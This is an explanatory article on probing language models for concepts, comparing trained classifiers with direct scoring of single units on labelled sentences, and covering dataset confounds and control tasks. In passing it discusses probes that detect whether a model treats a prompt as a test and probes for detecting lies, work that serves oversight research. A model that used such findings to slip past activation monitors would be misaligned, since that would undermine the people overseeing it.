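# Probing Language Models for Concepts: Trained Classifiers and Direct Scoring of Units on Labelled Sentences

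## What it means to find a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. To make a prediction, it computes a very large quantity of intermediate numbers from the input text. Researchers who probe a model for a concept want to know whether those numbers carry information about something a person can name, such as birds or toxic language. They can train a small classifier on the numbers, or they can check, without any training, whether any single number already separates sentences about birds from other sentences. With both methods, researchers must decide what counts as a concept.

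### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and first turns each one into a vector, a list of D numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a feed-forward block. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has 36 layers and a D of 1,280.

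The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at others, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. This lets the vector for "it" take in information from "heron" several words earlier. The feed-forward block, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to D numbers.

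Neither block overwrites what came before. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each block adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. If hₗ is that vector after layer l, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ), where h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁).

Someone looking for a concept at layer 30 may therefore find information that layer 3 added to the residual stream, whether or not any computation in between has used it.

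A unit is a single neuron, or one number in the output of one layer. Its activation is the value it takes on a given token. A sentence of twelve tokens gives twelve activations per unit, so researchers have to pool them to get one value for the whole sentence, for example by keeping the largest. The hidden representation is the vector of all activations at one layer, either for a token or for a pooled sentence.

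Researchers partly choose which numbers to count as "the output of a layer". *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) uses the outputs of four linear steps in every layer: two in the attention block, labelled A and Aproj, and two in the feed-forward block, labelled B and Bproj. In GPT-2 Large, these steps give 9 × 1,280 units in each of 36 layers, or 414,720 in total.

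Inside the feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so every axis of that longer vector has its own computational role. The axes of the residual stream have no such role, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and the model would compute the same thing although every individual number had changed. Barez and colleagues conclude that a single neuron can meaningfully stand for a concept in the feed-forward space, while in the residual stream a concept may lie along a direction that matches no neuron. The counts that Suau and colleagues report for GPT-2 Large partly fit this conclusion. Step B, whose output goes straight into the nonlinear function, contained good detectors for more than ten times as many concepts as the projection steps, which write to the residual stream. However, B also has four times as many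 units as either projection step, and so more chances of containing a detector.

### A concept as a set of examples

The follow-up paper *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) describes a concept as an "abstract idea" that a set of examples can convey. It represents each concept as a collection of sentences, labelled 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they do not. This approach was adapted from image research. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), a user can define "striped" with photographs of striped things and, for contrast, random photographs. Some experiments in that paper used only 30 images from a search engine. The concept need not be one of the labels the model was trained on, and a person who knows nothing about the model can define it. In text, labelled sentences can define a broad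 concept such as "sport" or a narrower one such as "world cup". They can also separate two meanings of one word, such as "note" as a reminder and "note" as a musical sound.

A set of examples picks out whatever the positive examples share and the negative ones lack, which may be more or less than the person who collected them had in mind. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" concept from images and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to "CEO" all showed pinstripes, apparently because the example images had included suits and ties along with chief executives.

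Two studies can likewise both report on "bird" and have tested somewhat different things. In the dataset that Suau and colleagues compiled in 2020, the positive sentences for a concept of this type contain a keyword with a particular dictionary sense, and the negative sentences do not contain the keyword. A sentence about a heron that never uses the word "bird" could therefore count as a negative. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues use the same method to compare models with human judgements, but they had a language model write stories and factual descriptions about each concept, and took the negatives from the sentences for all the other concepts. They concede that a sentence about cats, which would be a negative for "dog", may also mention dogs.

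The definition is therefore a working one, which specifies what an experiment measures but leaves open what a concept is and what it would take for a model to have one. Other authors do say what a concept is. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines it as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent, anything from words beginning with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. Under that definition, a concept exists only once a model has learned the pattern, whereas a set of bird sentences exists before anyone has chosen a model. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human vocabulary covers. A method that starts from labelled sentences cannot look for those. Belinkov makes the same complaint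 about trained classifiers in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), because researchers have to name the property in advance and tend to choose properties for which annotated data already exist.

### Two ways to look for "bird"

Suppose a researcher has 500 sentences that contain the concept "bird" and 500 that do not. To train a probe, the researcher runs them all through GPT-2 Large and stores each sentence's hidden representation at one layer, a vector h of 1,280 numbers. The probe is usually a linear classifier, which computes a score w · h + b. Training adjusts the 1,280 weights in w and the constant b to make the score high for bird sentences and low for the rest, while the language model stays unchanged. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training. If the accuracy is well above chance, the layer contains information that a simple formula can use to detect "bird".

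To score units directly, the researcher runs the same sentences through the model and records one pooled activation per sentence for each of the 414,720 units. The researcher then ranks the thousand sentences by each unit's activation, from highest to lowest. If nearly all the bird sentences are at the top of a unit's ranking, that unit is an expert unit for "bird". The usual measure is average precision, which is higher when the bird sentences are concentrated nearer the top. This method fits no weights, but the researcher still uses the labels to choose which units to keep, so the choice of units is fitted to the data.

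Choosing one unit in a layer amounts to choosing a linear classifier with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. So if a layer contains an excellent bird unit, some linear probe on that layer must do at least as well, given the same pooling. But a probe can also combine hundreds of units that are each poor detectors, in which case a search through single units would find little. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues took an approach between the two, training a probe and then using its weights to identify individual neurons that had learned a concept.

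### Where the contrast comes from

In their 2020 paper, Suau and colleagues distinguish their method from training classifiers on a model's features. Under the heading "intermediate discriminators", they describe a common practice of taking a dataset representative of a downstream task, meaning a task people want to use the model for, and training a classifier on selected intermediate features to see how well they discriminate. They credit this work as an inspiration, but they train no classifier and instead treat the units of the trained model as "classifiers themselves". They also replace the task dataset with 1,641 concepts unrelated to any final task.

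Only the first of these departures belongs to the method, since a researcher could also train 1,641 probes, one per concept, or score units on a single task. The description of the older work is also somewhat narrow. According to Belinkov, people took up probing classifiers largely because performance on downstream tasks revealed too little about what representations encode, and they probed for simple properties such as the tense of a verb or the part of speech of a word. The remaining difference is whether a classifier has to be trained. A trained probe may succeed partly because it has its own parameters and can memorise its training data, whereas scoring a single unit adds no parameters. Unit scoring therefore fits with a family of methods Belinkov describes, which extract linguistic properties from attention weights or from distances between word vectors without learning new parameters.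 Belinkov recommends these methods where possible because they avoid some of the doubts about what a probe has learned.

Researchers have since used the method for purposes its inventors did not stress in 2020. Besides the comparison with human judgements at Apple, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) applies it to BLOOM, a multilingual model, at successive stages of training to see whether the same units come to specialise in the same concept across languages.

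### Two forerunners

The idea of scoring units against labels came from computer vision. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took networks that classify images and compared every unit in a layer with a large set of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and measured the overlap with each labelled concept as the shared area divided by the combined area. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio was above 0.04. That threshold is low, but they report that changing it did not affect how networks compared. They also applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which preserves all the information in it. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, so concepts in that layer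 lined up with individual units more than with random directions.

For text, the best-known precedent is the "sentiment neuron" reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The model was a recurrent network with 4,096 units, trained to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. A threshold on the value of one unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, against 92.88 per cent for a classifier on all 4,096. When the researchers fixed that unit at a positive or negative value, the model wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. They noticed the unit after training a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and inspecting how much each feature contributed, not by scoring units one at a time. The work is a precursor of both methods, because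 a trained classifier led the researchers to a unit that could classify reviews by itself.

### Decodable, localised, used

A researcher who reports finding "bird" in a model may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A concept is decodable if one can predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a new sentence contains it. Training a classifier on a hidden representation tests this, and so does finding a single unit with a high score, since that unit can also be used to predict the concept. Decodability is a modest claim. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may succeed by picking up a feature that is only correlated with the target, and that a sufficiently flexible probe may succeed by fitting noise. One safeguard is a control task, which compares the probe with one trained on random labels. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret,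 since the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

A concept is localised if it is represented in only a few units. A high-scoring unit is some evidence of this, but a researcher also has to compare the best unit, or a small group of units, with a classifier that sees the whole layer. The gap of 0.58 percentage points between the sentiment neuron and its full network is evidence of this kind. Even then, a unit that represents "bird" may be polysemantic, meaning that it also responds to unrelated concepts. The term's meaning also varies between papers. Barez and colleagues use "knowledge localisation" for finding the components that causally affect a behaviour, which already includes part of the third claim.

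The third claim is that the model uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on the activations in question. Only an intervention, in which the researcher changes activations while the model runs, tests this directly. Suau and colleagues tried this with "bird". They gave GPT-2 Large the opening "Once upon a time" and held the top-ranked bird units at a value typical of sentences that contain the concept. With no units held, the model continued with a friend who used to teach high school English. With 60 units held, it wrote of "an invasion of house sparrows", and with 200 it broke down into repetitions of "bird". These single samples from one prompt illustrate the effect but don't measure it. Still, they are a kind of evidence that ranking units cannot provide.

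The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that carrying information about a feature is far too easy to be enough for representing it. A street map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, and the map does not represent the ink. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman does not insist that all four conditions are necessary. Decoding a feature from a state tests only the first condition, and testing the others requires interventions. None of the conditions depends on how many units are involved, so a concept spread thinly over a whole layer could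 still count as represented. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are concepts in any richer sense.

A probe can pick up features that a model uses along with many that it hardly uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true or a false statement. The experiment split the probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. It then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing the features that appeared in both changed the model's answer in up to 27 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number of features that appeared only in the alignment ranking and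 1 per cent for random features.

A model's prediction can also depend on activations from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects changed the prediction, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from these activations, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction. A researcher who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would have chosen the wrong layer.

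## Describing a concept with labelled sentences

Trained probes and single units can both score highly by tracking an accidental difference between the positive and negative sentences, much as suits and ties skewed the "CEO" concept. The risk is greater when a researcher searches hundreds of thousands of units, because one of them is likely to track whatever separates the two sets most easily, even if that is not the concept.

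### The 2020 collection

Suau and colleagues built their 1,641 concept datasets from OneSeC, a corpus of Wikipedia sentences in which one noun per sentence is labelled with its meaning. The labels come from WordNet, a lexical database that lists the separate senses of English words. The label bird%1:05:00 stands for the animal, and bird%1:13:00 for its meat. The word comes before the percent sign, and the numbers after it identify the sense.

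For each label with more than 100 sentences, they used those sentences as positives and chose negatives in one of two ways. For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the negatives are drawn at random from sentences labelled for other words. For 297 "homograph" concepts, the negatives contain the same word with a different meaning. They kept between 100 and 1,000 positives and between 100 and 1,000 negatives for each concept, about 1,500 sentences per concept and 2.5 million in all.

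The main text of the 2020 paper describes the negatives of a sense concept as sentences without the keyword, but according to its appendix they were selected only by their labelled word. A sentence labelled for "nest" can also mention a bird, so a few negatives may contain the keyword unless a further filter removed them. Few negatives for "bird" can have contained it, because the best unit in GPT-2 Large reached an average precision of 0.9995.

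In their follow-up paper, Suau and colleagues used more negative sentences than positive ones because, they argue, sentences without a concept vary much more than sentences with it. They describe the exact numbers as arbitrary, a compromise between the amount of computation and how well the sentences represent the concept. They did not test the effect of dataset size.

### Detecting a word and detecting a meaning

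A unit might respond to the word "lead" whatever it means. In the sense test for lead the metal, every positive sentence contains the word and almost no negative does, so the unit ranks the positives above the negatives nearly perfectly. In the homograph test, the negatives also contain the word but use it in another sense, such as a runner's lead in a race. The unit responds to positives and negatives alike, so its average precision drops to about the chance level, which is the share of positives.

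The appendix of the 2020 paper lists the best score that any unit in GPT-2 Large reached for each concept. For "lead", the metal scored 0.9871 and the advantage in a race 0.9933, each against sentences about other words, and the best unit for separating the two meanings scored 0.9911. For "bird", the animal scored 0.9995, but the best unit for separating living birds from bird meat scored only 0.6660, so the first score may depend a good deal on the word itself. Two meanings of "inspiration" scored 1.0000 and 0.9998 against sentences about other words, but only 0.4088 against each other. "Note", which Suau and colleagues use to introduce the idea of separating meanings, scored 0.9966 against sentences about other words but does not appear in the homograph list.

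A concept can pass both tests without having a unit that detects its meaning. Each score is the maximum over all 414,720 units, so a word detector could score highest on the sense test for "lead" while a different unit scores highest on the homograph test. To claim that one unit responds to the metal, a researcher has to score that same unit on both tests.

The layers where the units occur fit this reading. Sense concepts were most common in the shallow layers of GPT-2 Large, whereas few homograph concepts had a good unit in the first blocks. A layer near the input has done little to combine a word with its context, so one would expect word detectors there.

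### Labels that come from topics

The homograph test removes the keyword as a cue but not the topic of the sentence, which is a strong cue because of how OneSeC assigns its labels. A program labels the sentences, without human annotators. Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2019) assumed in *Just “OneSeC” for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data* that a word keeps a single meaning throughout a Wikipedia category, which is a group of pages on related subjects. The program therefore labels every "spring" in the Mechanics category as the metal device and every "spring" in the Seasons category as the time of year.

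To choose the label, the program counts the other words in the category's sentences that contain "spring". It compares this list with a ready-made word list for each meaning and picks the meaning whose list matches best. The match is better when the two lists share more words and when those words rank high on both. The program then draws sentences from the categories that match each meaning most closely, taking fewer for rarer meanings. Suau and colleagues dropped any label with 100 sentences or fewer, so their set lacks many rare meanings.

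Scarlini and colleagues checked the corpus by training a system on it to identify word meanings. The system scored 69.0 out of 100 on five English test sets combined, compared with 70.4 when trained on a hand-annotated corpus. This is good evidence that the labels are useful for training, but it does not measure what share of them are correct. Suau and colleagues call their dataset weakly annotated and acknowledge inconsistencies in the source.

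A positive sentence for lead the metal probably comes from a page about materials or chemistry, and its negatives from pages about sport. A unit with low values on sports writing in general, or one that responds to any metal, could score highly without distinguishing the meanings of "lead". The homograph scores are compatible with this. "Suspension" as a pause against "suspension" as a mixture of particles in a fluid, two meanings from distant subjects, scored 0.9972. "Market" as the world of commerce against "market" as the customers for a product, which are closer in meaning, scored 0.5240. But closer meanings are also harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to topic, so we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

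Some low scores look more like the result of labelling errors. In WordNet, a "broadcaster" can be a machine for scattering seed or a person who speaks on the radio. Sentences about the two rarely share a topic, yet the best unit scored 0.5145. Either no single unit in GPT-2 Large separates the two meanings, or the program labelled ordinary broadcasters as seed machines. Someone would have to read the sentences to find out which.

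When Suau and colleagues held 100 of GPT-2 Large's units for the metal "lead" at a high value, the model continued "Once upon a time" with text that mentioned nickel, zinc, copper and chrome, but never lead. They take this as a sign that the method depends on the meaning and not on the keyword, but units that respond to metals in general would have had the same effect.

### Generated sentences

A corpus limits researchers to the concepts it covers. OneSeC, for example, covers only nouns, because the word lists it relies on exist mainly for nouns. A language model can generate as many sentences as needed about almost any concept. Fedzechkina and colleagues generated their sentences this way, taking concepts from MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They gave the model each word with its part of speech and WordNet definition, and asked for facts and stories in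 equal shares, ten sentences at a time.

Their prompts also told the model to refer to the concept only by name, "without including specific classes, types, or names" of it. Every positive sentence in a "bird" dataset should therefore contain the word "bird" and not mention particular kinds, such as herons. This avoids sentences whose subject is unclear, but it makes the keyword a stronger cue, and the study did not include a homograph test, which would remove that cue.

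Generated sentences can also repeat wording from the prompt. The prompt for "poppy" included the definition "annual or biennial or perennial herbs having showy flowers", and one sentence generated by the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct describes poppies as plants that grow "annually, biennially, or perennially". If many positive examples repeat such phrases, a unit that responds to gardening vocabulary will look like a poppy unit.

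Generated data has one advantage when the negatives are sentences written for other concepts, as in this study. The same model wrote the positives and the negatives in response to the same prompts, so both should have about the same style and mix of facts and stories. If Mistral's sentences about poppies had been compared with sentences from Wikipedia, a unit could have separated them by style alone.

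### How stable the chosen units are

Before comparing models with people, Fedzechkina and colleagues tested whether different sentences for the same concept lead to the same expert units. They took 50 word pairs from MEN and generated 7,000 positive sentences per concept with GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and an internal Apple model with 80 billion parameters. They scored the units of GPT-2 with 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 positive sentences and either 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. They repeated each combination eight times with a new random draw of sentences.

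Two draws were compared by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of expert units found in both divided by the number found in either. It was about 0.8, which means that two equally large sets share about 89 per cent of their units. More positive sentences raised the overlap, but only slightly beyond 300, and 400 did as well as 500. Trained probes may need far fewer positive sentences, according to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026).

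The model used to generate the sentences also mattered little. GPT-4 wrote the most varied sentences, with a ratio of distinct words to total words of 0.34, against 0.21 for the Apple model and 0.18 for Mistral. The expert sets found with GPT-4's sentences overlapped slightly more from draw to draw, but not enough to justify the cost. The later analyses used 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, all generated by Mistral.

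With 2,000 negatives, the expert sets overlapped less at the higher thresholds for average precision, and the overlap varied more, although more data would be expected to give steadier results. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a larger negative set may contain more sentences about the concept. Suppose a unit detects dogs perfectly, but 3 per cent of the negatives for "dog" are really about dogs. With 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, the unit ranks 30 mislabelled sentences among the positives, so its average precision is about 400/430, or 0.93. With 2,000 negatives there are 60 such sentences, and its average precision falls to about 400/460, or 0.87. A threshold of 0.9 would accept this unit with the smaller set and reject it with the larger one. The number of mislabelled sentences also changes with each draw, so units near the threshold move in and out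 of the expert set.

They also suggest that polysemantic units contribute. A unit that responds to both dogs and boats looks like a good dog detector until the negatives include enough sentences about boats, which is more likely in a larger set. A simpler effect, which they do not discuss, may also contribute. Average precision falls for any imperfect unit as the share of positives falls, so fewer units pass a fixed threshold, and the overlap between two small sets varies more than the overlap between two large ones. The study did not separate these explanations.

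The stability test is limited because all eight draws came from sentences that answered the same prompts. If every positive sentence contains the keyword, every draw will find the same units that detect that word. The comparison of generating models, as described, also measures how well draws agree for each model, not whether GPT-4's sentences and Mistral's pick out the same units. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) have since published the study as *ExpertLens*, which reports representations that are stable across models and datasets.

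### Length, format and other shortcuts

Sentence length matters especially for unit scoring, because researchers usually keep a unit's highest activation in a sentence, which tends to be larger for longer sentences. This kind of pooling gives one number for a sentence of any length, and Suau and colleagues chose it to make their method independent of length. If a unit has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding some value on any token, and tokens are independent, it will exceed that value at least once in about 10 per cent of ten-token sentences and 33 per cent of forty-token sentences. When the positives are longer than the negatives, many unrelated units will therefore score above chance, which is one sign that length is affecting the scores. Another is a unit whose activation rises with length among the negatives alone.

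Researchers who train probes have documented several shortcuts of this kind, and the lessons also apply to direct scoring, since both methods depend on the same sort of dataset. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as real use. The test prompts were in the style of a benchmark and the real-use prompts in a casual style. Even after the experimenters matched the distribution of lengths and removed telltale items such as "Answer:" fields, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy from the format. The experimenters then added casual tests and real-use prompts in benchmark style, so that format no longer predicted the label. The same design would suit a concept dataset in which, say, most of the positives are encyclopaedia entries and most of the negatives are dialogue.

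Another way to expose a shortcut is to build a separate dataset to test for it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most earlier probes for lying did well on replies from models playing a persona that contradicts the facts. Their AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, was between 0.86 and 0.94. But further datasets, built around possible confounds, gave evidence that some of these probes were tracking how likely a statement was, or whether the model was complying with a request, instead of whether the statement was true.

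Researchers can also vary likely confounds on purpose when they build a dataset. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) generated data in four languages, four lengths from about 20 to 200 words, four tones and four styles of text. It trained probes on one variety and tested them on the others, for instance training on short texts and testing on long ones, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This suggests that the probes did not depend much on those four properties, but researchers can only vary the properties they think of.

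Test sentences that a model saw in training can distort a comparison between models, because some models may have memorised them. They do not necessarily bias the scores within one model, since the positives and the negatives are equally familiar. Suau and colleagues chose OneSeC, which is drawn from Wikipedia, partly because OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia. But BERT and RoBERTa, two other models in the 2020 comparison, were trained on it. Researchers can check for memorisation by testing whether a model scores lower on sentences written after its training ended. Generated sentences reduce the problem but do not remove it, since the model that writes them may repeat passages from its own training data. Fedzechkina and colleagues could not check the training text of the Pythia models they studied, because the dataset is no longer available.

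### A checklist for the sentences

- Define the concept in one sentence, then read a random sample of both sets against the definition and record how many labels are wrong.
- Include positives that never use the keyword, such as sentences about herons for "bird", and negatives that use it in another sense. Score the same unit on both kinds.
- Take some of the negatives from the same topic as the positives.
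- Collect or generate both sets in the same way, with the same sources, prompts and formats in the same proportions.
- Match sentence lengths. Then calculate the average precision of sentence length by itself, and of the presence of the keyword by itself, and compare every unit with these two figures.
- Read the negatives that the best units rank highest. They are either mislabelled or a clue to what else the units respond to.
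- Repeat the scoring with fresh draws, then with sentences from another model or from people, and report how far the expert sets overlap.
- Find out whether the model's training data included the source, particularly before comparing models.

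## Training a classifier on hidden representations

A researcher who has a concept dataset can fit a classifier to one layer's activations and test how well it labels new sentences. Researchers have studied language models this way for about a decade, and Google now runs such classifiers on Gemini, its main language model, to detect hacking attempts. Interpreting the score is harder than fitting the classifier, because a high score can come from the concept, from an accident of the data or from the classifier's own capacity to memorise. Much of the research since 2019 has been about distinguishing these causes.

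### The procedure

The researcher divides the 1,000 "bird" sentences from the earlier example into, say, 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The researcher then pools the token vectors at one layer of GPT-2 Large into one vector per sentence. Many researchers average the token vectors (mean pooling). Others keep only the last token's vector, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only that vector can depend on the whole sentence.

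The standard probe is logistic regression. If h is the pooled vector, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so p serves as the probability that the sentence contains the concept. Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where N is the number of training sentences and yᵢ is 1 for a positive sentence and 0 for a negative one. The first part grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ, with the validation sentences.

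A simpler probe needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the vectors of the positive training sentences to get μ₊ and those of the negative ones to get μ₋, and sets

w = μ₊ − μ₋ and b = −½ w · (μ₊ + μ₋).

This difference-of-means probe labels a sentence positive if its vector lies closer to μ₊ than to μ₋. It treats each unit separately. If a unit varies a lot for reasons unrelated to birds, logistic regression can shrink its weight or use another unit to cancel the noise. The difference-of-means probe can do neither, but it also has less freedom to overfit the training set.

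A small nonlinear probe, usually an MLP, adds a hidden layer and computes W₂ g(W₁h), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. It can detect a concept that depends on a combination of units, such as one being high while another is low, which a weighted sum may miss.

Accuracy on the training sentences means very little. When there are fewer training sentences than units, as with 600 sentences and 1,280 units, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researcher therefore reports accuracy on the test sentences. With 200 test sentences, an accuracy of 95 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two layers may be due to chance.

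The researcher then repeats this for each layer. They should use the validation sentences to choose the best layer, because the highest of 36 test scores will tend to be too high. Even then, the layer's score also depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the model and the model's training data, as Belinkov explains.

### Early probes of whole sentences

The first probing studies, in 2015, examined fixed word vectors. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, extended the idea to vectors that represent whole sentences. They tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, the words in it and their order from its vector alone, using 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, 150,000 of them for training. They compared the average of a sentence's word vectors with a vector from an autoencoder, a recurrent network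 trained to compress a sentence into one vector and then reproduce it.

To predict sentence length, the classifier had to choose among eight ranges, and always guessing the most common one would have been right 20.1 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was between 82 and 87 per cent with most of the autoencoder's vectors and between 45 and 65 per cent with averaged word vectors. The result for averaged vectors was unexpected, since an average does not show how many words went into it. Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one and accuracy fell only slightly, so the choice of words was not the main reason. They found that the averaged vectors have smaller norms for longer sentences, because word vectors have values scattered around zero and cancel out more as more of them are averaged.

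Taking the highest activation in a sentence favours long sentences, as the previous section described, and mean pooling also keeps information about length. If the positive sentences in a concept dataset are longer than the negatives, a probe can use the size of the pooled vector to tell them apart.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten tasks that many later studies reused. Each had 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, all between 5 and 28 words long. Some tasks tested surface properties, such as which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Others tested grammar, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, or meaning, such as whether a random word had replaced the original. In the task of telling past from present tense, the training and test sets used different target verb forms,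 so a probe could not succeed by memorising them. The equivalent for "bird" would be to keep some kinds of bird out of the training sentences and test on those.

Several of their results show how scores can mislead. On tense, the average of the word vectors scored 89.1 per cent, and the best encoder trained on translation scored 90.5. The encoder's score is weak evidence that it identified the main verb, because in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe could do well without finding it. On the task with the replaced word, the average scored 54.2 per cent, barely above chance, and the translation encoders scored about 73, which is better evidence that they captured something beyond the individual words.

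Low scores were just as hard to interpret. When the probe had to identify which of the 1,000 words was present, an autoencoder trained only to reproduce its input scored 17.5 per cent, while averaged word vectors scored 91.6 per cent. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stored the words in a form that their MLP probe could not easily read.

One encoder had learned to produce parse trees, which are diagrams of grammatical structure, by training on the output of the same parsing program that supplied some of the probing labels. A probe on this encoder matched the labels for whether the subject was singular or plural 95.1 per cent of the time, although a check by hand suggested that only about 88 per cent of those labels were correct. The encoder had apparently learned the parser's mistakes as well. When a program labels the sentences, a probe that agrees with the labels more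 often than a careful reader would may be reproducing the program's errors.

### Probes of words and phrases

In 2019, two studies probed the vectors of individual words rather than whole sentences. Models such as ELMo (a recurrent language model) and BERT (a transformer) compute these vectors afresh for each context. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained an MLP probe on only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of a sentence to predict, for example, whether "Disney" and "it" referred to the same thing. The probe had no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it used from there had to come through those vectors.

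They also trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. The larger version of BERT had an average F1 score of 87.3 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100), but the word vectors it started from already scored 75.2. For ELMo, context added 15.4 points on labelling the type of a phrase, but only 1.0 on one test of finer shades of meaning, bringing the score to 83.1. Without the baseline, that score would have suggested that the model handled meaning well. A probe given one neighbouring word on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap between plain word vectors and ELMo, so much of what context contributed came from adjacent words.

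Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used only linear probes because they wanted to measure what a simple classifier could extract. They built seventeen tasks and probed every layer. On the ten tasks they could compare with earlier work, the best layers of the larger BERT averaged 85.07, against 59.94 for GloVe vectors, which are the same in every context, and 83.44 for the best purpose-built systems from before pretrained models. The most useful layer across tasks was generally the first in recurrent models and one near the middle in transformers. A researcher who probes only the last layer of a transformer may therefore miss a concept that is easy to extract from a middle layer.

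Linear probes did badly on some tasks. In detecting grammatical errors from ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 29.37 and an MLP 47.45. In identifying the constituent three levels above a word in the parse tree, the linear probe scored 67.50, the MLP 78.80, and a probe with its own recurrent layer 84.96. The vectors contained at least some of the information in a form that a linear probe could not use. But a probe with its own recurrent layer can also learn much of a task itself, so researchers needed a way to measure how much of a score came from the probe rather than the vectors.

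### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that the language model could not have helped with. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for all occurrences of that word. "Heron" might always be a preposition. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

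selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, probes that looked equally good on the real task differed greatly on the control:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP could have reached much of its 97.3 per cent by memorising words. In the task of finding the word that another word depends on grammatically, a large MLP scored higher on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and was then the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer helped while barely reducing accuracy.

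Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than from its second (96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because probes can read word identity more easily from that layer.

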